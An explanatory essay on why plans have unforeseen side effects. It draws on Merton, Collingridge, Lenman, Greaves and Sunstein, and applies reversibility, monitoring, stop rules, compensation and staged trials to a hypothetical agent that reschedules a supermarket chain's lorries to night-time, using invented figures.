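A careful review of the evidence available at the time could have prevented the introduction of the toads, but not the use of CFCs in the 1930s. Discovering a harm late may help little, as with the toads, which nobody has found a way to remove from the mainland. IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), from an environmental policy institute, lists invasive species among the harms that people cannot reverse within human timescales.

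### Merton's five causes

The sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain such failures in a 1936 article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He gave five causes.

**Ignorance** is a lack of the knowledge needed to make a prediction. Merton didn't think people should always acquire that knowledge before acting, since anyone who tried to learn everything about every decision would have no time for anything else.

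**Error** includes the assumption that whatever worked before will work again. The sugar researchers' faith in the Puerto Rican results is an example.

**Immediate interest** makes people want the intended result so much that they don't consider other effects. Growers who are losing their crop to grubs don't want to think about how the remedy might affect lizards.

**Basic values** can have the same effect when people feel bound to act in a certain way regardless of the consequences. Merton's example came from Max Weber, who argued that the Protestant duty to work hard and live simply made people rich, and that their wealth then weakened their sense of that duty.

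A **self-defeating prediction** changes the behaviour it describes. Marx predicted that workers would become steadily poorer, and Merton suggested that this prediction helped to spread trade unions, which slowed the process.

Every cause except ignorance can mislead people who have, or could easily get, the facts they need. These causes also apply to an agent with a narrow goal, because an instruction to cut delivery costs gives it an immediate interest from the start. The chain should therefore ask somebody with no stake in the saving to look for what the planner left out.

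### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting until the effects are obvious makes them harder to control. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described what he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but don't know enough about its social effects to know what to change. Later they know the effects, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

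A timetable is smaller than a technology, but it can also become hard to change. On the first morning, the chain can cancel night deliveries with a few keystrokes. A year later, it has sold the lorries it used by day, the drivers have new contracts, and the stores have moved their shelf-stacking to dawn. The chain now has many more reasons to resist the residents' evidence, even though that evidence is far better than it was.

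The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that a new technology often does harm in familiar ways. Even when an engine is new, people know what its exhaust contains and how to regulate it. In civil aviation, the causes of a disaster are complicated and hard to predict, so engineers build in several layers of protection. He finds that control has been hardest where people first had to discover how a substance does harm, as with CFCs, or where the harm depends on how people react.

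On this account, the lorries' noise poses little of a dilemma because acoustics is an old science. Their effect on where people choose to live or work is much harder to predict. Parson lists successes but also warns that dealing with a harm later works only if it causes no sudden collapse or permanent damage in nature.

### Cluelessness

James Lenman argued in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) that unforeseeable effects are a serious problem for consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its total consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. His argument is roughly that tiny disturbances affect when people conceive children, and therefore which children are born. Those children have descendants, so the differences multiply for centuries. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler.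 Lenman concludes that if all consequences count, the unforeseeable ones will far outweigh the foreseeable ones, and nobody has much idea which acts are right.

A lorry that wakes a couple at 2 a.m. could have consequences of this sort. The usual reply is that they cancel out when people calculate what to expect. Suppose the foreseeable harm is 900 points, and some distant descendant does either X points of good or X points of harm, with equal likelihood. The expected total is then

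$$-900 + \tfrac{1}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}X = -900$$

The foreseeable harm decides the matter, however large X is. Lenman anticipated this reply and rejected it, because having no reason to expect good rather than harm isn't the same as knowing the two are equally likely.

In "Cluelessness" (2016), Hilary Greaves defended the reply for what she called simple cluelessness, where every story about a good descendant has a matching story about a bad one. She thought the reply failed for complex cluelessness, where people have definite reasons to expect large indirect effects in both directions but no agreed way to weigh them. Her main example was a charity that saves children's lives and so may change the size of a population, which could have further good or bad effects.

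Neither argument is a reason for the supermarket to ignore next month's noise. The residents' sleep does not depend on who is born in 2300, and the chain can owe people protection from a harm it foresees without knowing the total value of its actions. The arguments are a stronger objection to a review meant to add up every effect. If cheap night deliveries made the town grow, the growth might bring jobs and clinics, or congestion and higher rents, and a single net score for the next fifty years would be mostly guesswork. The review should state the period and the people it covers, and its conclusions should be limited to them.

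### Why more simulation is not enough

Simulating the plan in more detail helps with effects that reviewers could have worked out. For example, the queue at the depot gate would appear in any decent traffic simulation. But three problems remain however much computing power the chain buys.

One problem is that a model may lack variables it needs. An atmospheric model without cloud particles will miss the ozone hole even if it is run ten thousand times. Klassen and colleagues recommend teaching planning models more of an action's effects than any one goal requires. A richer model would omit less, but its builders would still have to decide what to observe.

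People also adapt to the plan. When cars use less fuel, driving costs less and people drive more, which cancels up to a third of the saving, according to research that Parson cites. If other drivers filled a third of the road space that 120 lorries leave by day, the daytime benefit would be the same as removing only 80. Adaptation can also make a forecast come true. Collingridge described energy planners who expected demand to grow and built power stations to meet it. Consumers then used the extra supply, and the planners took that as proof of their forecast. A simulation can include such reactions if somebody thinks of them. Parson wants assessors to speculate more freely about the question "how might people want to use this capability" and to say explicitly how uncertain their answers are.

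The third problem is sensitivity to initial conditions. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simulated weather forecast from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. In a system like this, errors keep doubling. If they double every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately allows about ten more doublings, which extends a useful forecast by only 20 days.

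If one lorry leaves a minute late, the average noise on a road barely changes, but the delay can determine whether that lorry collides with a particular cyclist at a particular corner. Reviewers can therefore forecast how often accidents will happen, but they can't predict a specific one.

### Reversible actions

Collingridge's own answer was to choose options that people can correct. He wanted decisions for which it takes little time to discover and remedy a mistake, and for which the mistake costs little in the meantime. A rough formula captures this:

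$$\text{total harm} = \text{harm per night} \times (\text{nights to notice} + \text{nights to fix})$$

If a mistake disturbs 100 households a night and the chain takes ten nights to notice it and four to fix it, the total is 1,400 disturbed nights. Noticing it in five nights cuts the total to 900, even if the forecast is no better.

Agents make both delays harder to control. In *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, Kaffes warns that an agent can edit a database or send an email that nobody can take back, and that people may take hours or days to notice an error. Among other things, he advises recording what changed, when, which agent changed it and who relied on the change afterwards. Without a record of who relied on it, the chain could restore the timetable and still leave a haulage firm following the changed version.

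Keeping a plan reversible costs money. Collingridge preferred many small units to a few large ones and accepted that this gives up economies of scale. Suppose the chain needs special lorries for the night work. If it buys them and the plan fails early, it loses £200,000 on resale. Renting for the first six weeks costs £24,000. Renting first is worthwhile only if the chance of an early failure is above 12%, because the expected loss from buying is then more than the rent.

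### Monitoring outside the forecast

Two of the most important measurements in the history of CFCs came from people who weren't looking for damage. Lovelock was tracing air currents. The station at Halley Bay had been measuring ozone since the 1950s as part of an international study of the Earth, long before anyone suspected that CFCs could harm the ozone layer.

A chain that measures only what its forecast mentions will miss effects like these. Klassen and colleagues suggest that software which checks whether a running plan can still reach its goal should also track side effects that have occurred or might occur. To catch effects outside the software, someone who hasn't read the forecast could choose a few extra things to measure, such as sick days at the depot, calls to the council and takings at the café the day drivers used. It also helps to ask residents an open question such as "Has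 anything changed on your street lately?", because they may mention something that a questionnaire about lorries would miss.

Monitoring more signals produces more false alarms, just as adding reviewers does when each one can veto a plan. With 20 unrelated signals and a 5% false alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. An odd reading should therefore start an investigation, and only a confirmed or severe one should halt the plan. Comparing the street with a similar one that has no lorries makes the investigation easier, because a rise in sick days on both streets is probably due to flu.

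### Stop rules and compensation

A stop rule states in advance which result halts the plan, who can halt it and what happens next. Deciding this in advance matters because the costs of prevention are usually immediate and easy to assign, while those of failing to act are vaguer and come later, as the European Environment Agency's *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction* observes. A manager can see that halting the plan would lose £9,000 a week, but the only visible reason to halt it may be an unexplained graph.

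The rule should also cover missing data, so that if the sound meters fail, the plan does not expand until they work again. Halting the plan has side effects too. Drivers who rearranged their lives for night shifts would have to rearrange them again, so the chain should tell them before they start that the shifts may end.

Compensation is needed because some harm will happen before anyone stops it. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) propose that firms with hazardous technologies pay a bond up front, and that victims receive money faster and without proving fault. The supermarket could put £1,000 a week into a fund that an outsider manages. After a year the fund would hold £52,000, or about £87 for each home on the route, and any unclaimed money would go back to the supermarket.

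Residents would still have to show that the lorries caused the harm, which is hardest for effects nobody expected. Nobody can calculate how large a bond should be when the harm is unknown, and money can't bring back an extinct lizard species. Compensation works best for moderate harms that people can recognise, and it gives the chain a reason to avoid them.

### Precaution and Sunstein's objection

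Under the precautionary principle, people may, or in stronger versions must, act against a possible serious harm before they have proof of it. The European Environment Agency extends this to harms that nobody has identified, and suggests treating certain properties, such as a chemical's persistence in the environment, as warning signs. A reviewer in the 1930s would then have had at least one reason to worry about CFCs, even without any theory about ozone. A plan has comparable properties: how long its effects last, how far they spread and how hard they would be to recall.

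Warning signs produce false alarms as well. Argon stays in the air practically for ever and harms nobody.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a deeper objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that every option carries risks, so a strong precautionary principle forbids action, inaction and everything in between. It seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Keeping the deliveries by day also risks serious harm, since a lorry could hit a child on the way to school. CFCs were introduced as a safety measure, and a rule against uncertain dangers might have kept the more poisonous refrigerants they replaced in people's kitchens.

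Sunstein's argument defeats the principle only when it is applied to one option alone. He accepted weaker versions, under which a lack of certainty is no excuse for doing nothing, and he supported special care against catastrophes. The European Environment Agency also accepts that too much precaution wastes opportunities. In an agent's review, it makes sense to apply the principle by comparing plans. When two plans have similar known effects, the agent should choose the one that would be easier to undo.

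### The deliveries in three stages

Precaution can leave options between sending 120 lorries and sending none. Suppose the chain revises the main-road plan to use much quieter lorries, which cuts the sound exposure level of each pass from 85 decibels beside the road to 74. Even 120 lorries should then stay under the town's limit of 55. All the figures are invented.

| | First stage | Second stage | Full plan |
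|---|---|---|---|
| Lorries a night | 10 | 40 | 120 |
| Length | Two weeks | Four weeks | One year, then a new review |
| Forecast average beside the road | 46.9 dB | 50.1 dB | 53.8 dB |
| Measurements | The sound of each pass | The same, plus drivers' hours and a sleep survey of 60 households here and 60 on a similar street | The same, plus queues, resignations and the extra signals |
| Result that halts the plan | Passes average more than 75.3 dB | 12 more households sleep badly here than on the other street | The road exceeds 55 dB on three nights in a month, or a confirmed serious harm of any kind |

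The limit of 75.3 decibels per pass is the level at which 120 lorries would bring the road to exactly 55 decibels. Ten lorries that loud would still leave the road's average far below 55 decibels, so a chain that checked only that average would notice nothing wrong. Ten lorries over 14 nights make 140 passes, enough to estimate the average loudness of a pass to within about half a decibel if single passes typically vary by 3 decibels.

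The sleep rule is less precise. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 12 households out of 60, so the rule would seldom halt a harmless plan. But the lorries could disturb almost a fifth of the households without triggering a halt. A limit of six would protect more people but also halt more harmless plans, and somebody has to choose between the two limits before the answers come in.

Whatever triggers a halt, the scheduling software should restore the original timetable, and someone outside the delivery team should decide whether to try again.

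If the saving is proportional to the number of lorries, the chain gives up £8,250 a week in the first stage and £6,000 a week in the second. The total is £40,500, or four and a half weeks' full savings, not counting the cost of meters and surveys. That is a lot for one timetable, and most of an agent's plans wouldn't justify it. Staging also requires each stage to be reversible. Queensland released its toads in batches with a pause in between, but the first batch was already breeding by the time of the pause.

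### What the stages miss

Side effects can easily take longer to appear than six weeks of trials. Drivers may tolerate night shifts for half a year and then resign, and poor sleep may damage people's health over several years. In the extreme case of CFCs, production grew about fortyfold between 1945 and 1974, in effect a very long staged trial, and nobody saw any damage. Stopping emissions also works slowly. Rowland gives one of the main CFCs an average lifetime of 50 years in the atmosphere, so 20 years after the last emission, e^(−20/50), or 67%, of it would still be there.

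Other effects appear only at full scale. The depot gate can pass 25 lorries an hour. The first two stages send 10 and then 40 lorries over four hours, or 2.5 and 10 an hour, so neither produces a lasting queue. The full plan sends 30 an hour, so the queue grows by five lorries every hour and reaches 20 by 4 a.m., with engines running outside other people's homes. The first two stages would show no sign of this, because a lasting queue forms only when lorries arrive faster than the gate can pass them.

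Rare events are also easy to miss at a small scale. If none of the 1,260 deliveries in the two stages causes an accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,260, at 95% confidence. The full plan involves 43,800 deliveries a year, so six weeks without an accident could still be followed by up to about 100 accidents in the next year.

The chain can reduce these gaps, with some drawbacks. An extra stage at 80 lorries would still miss the queue, because that is only 20 an hour. A single night at 120 would reveal it, but would mean one bad night for the people near the depot. For delayed effects, the approval can expire after a year, so that the chain has to show what happened to the drivers and residents before it may continue. Until then, the chain should also keep some daytime lorries and contracts so that it can return to the old timetable if the approval isn't renewed.
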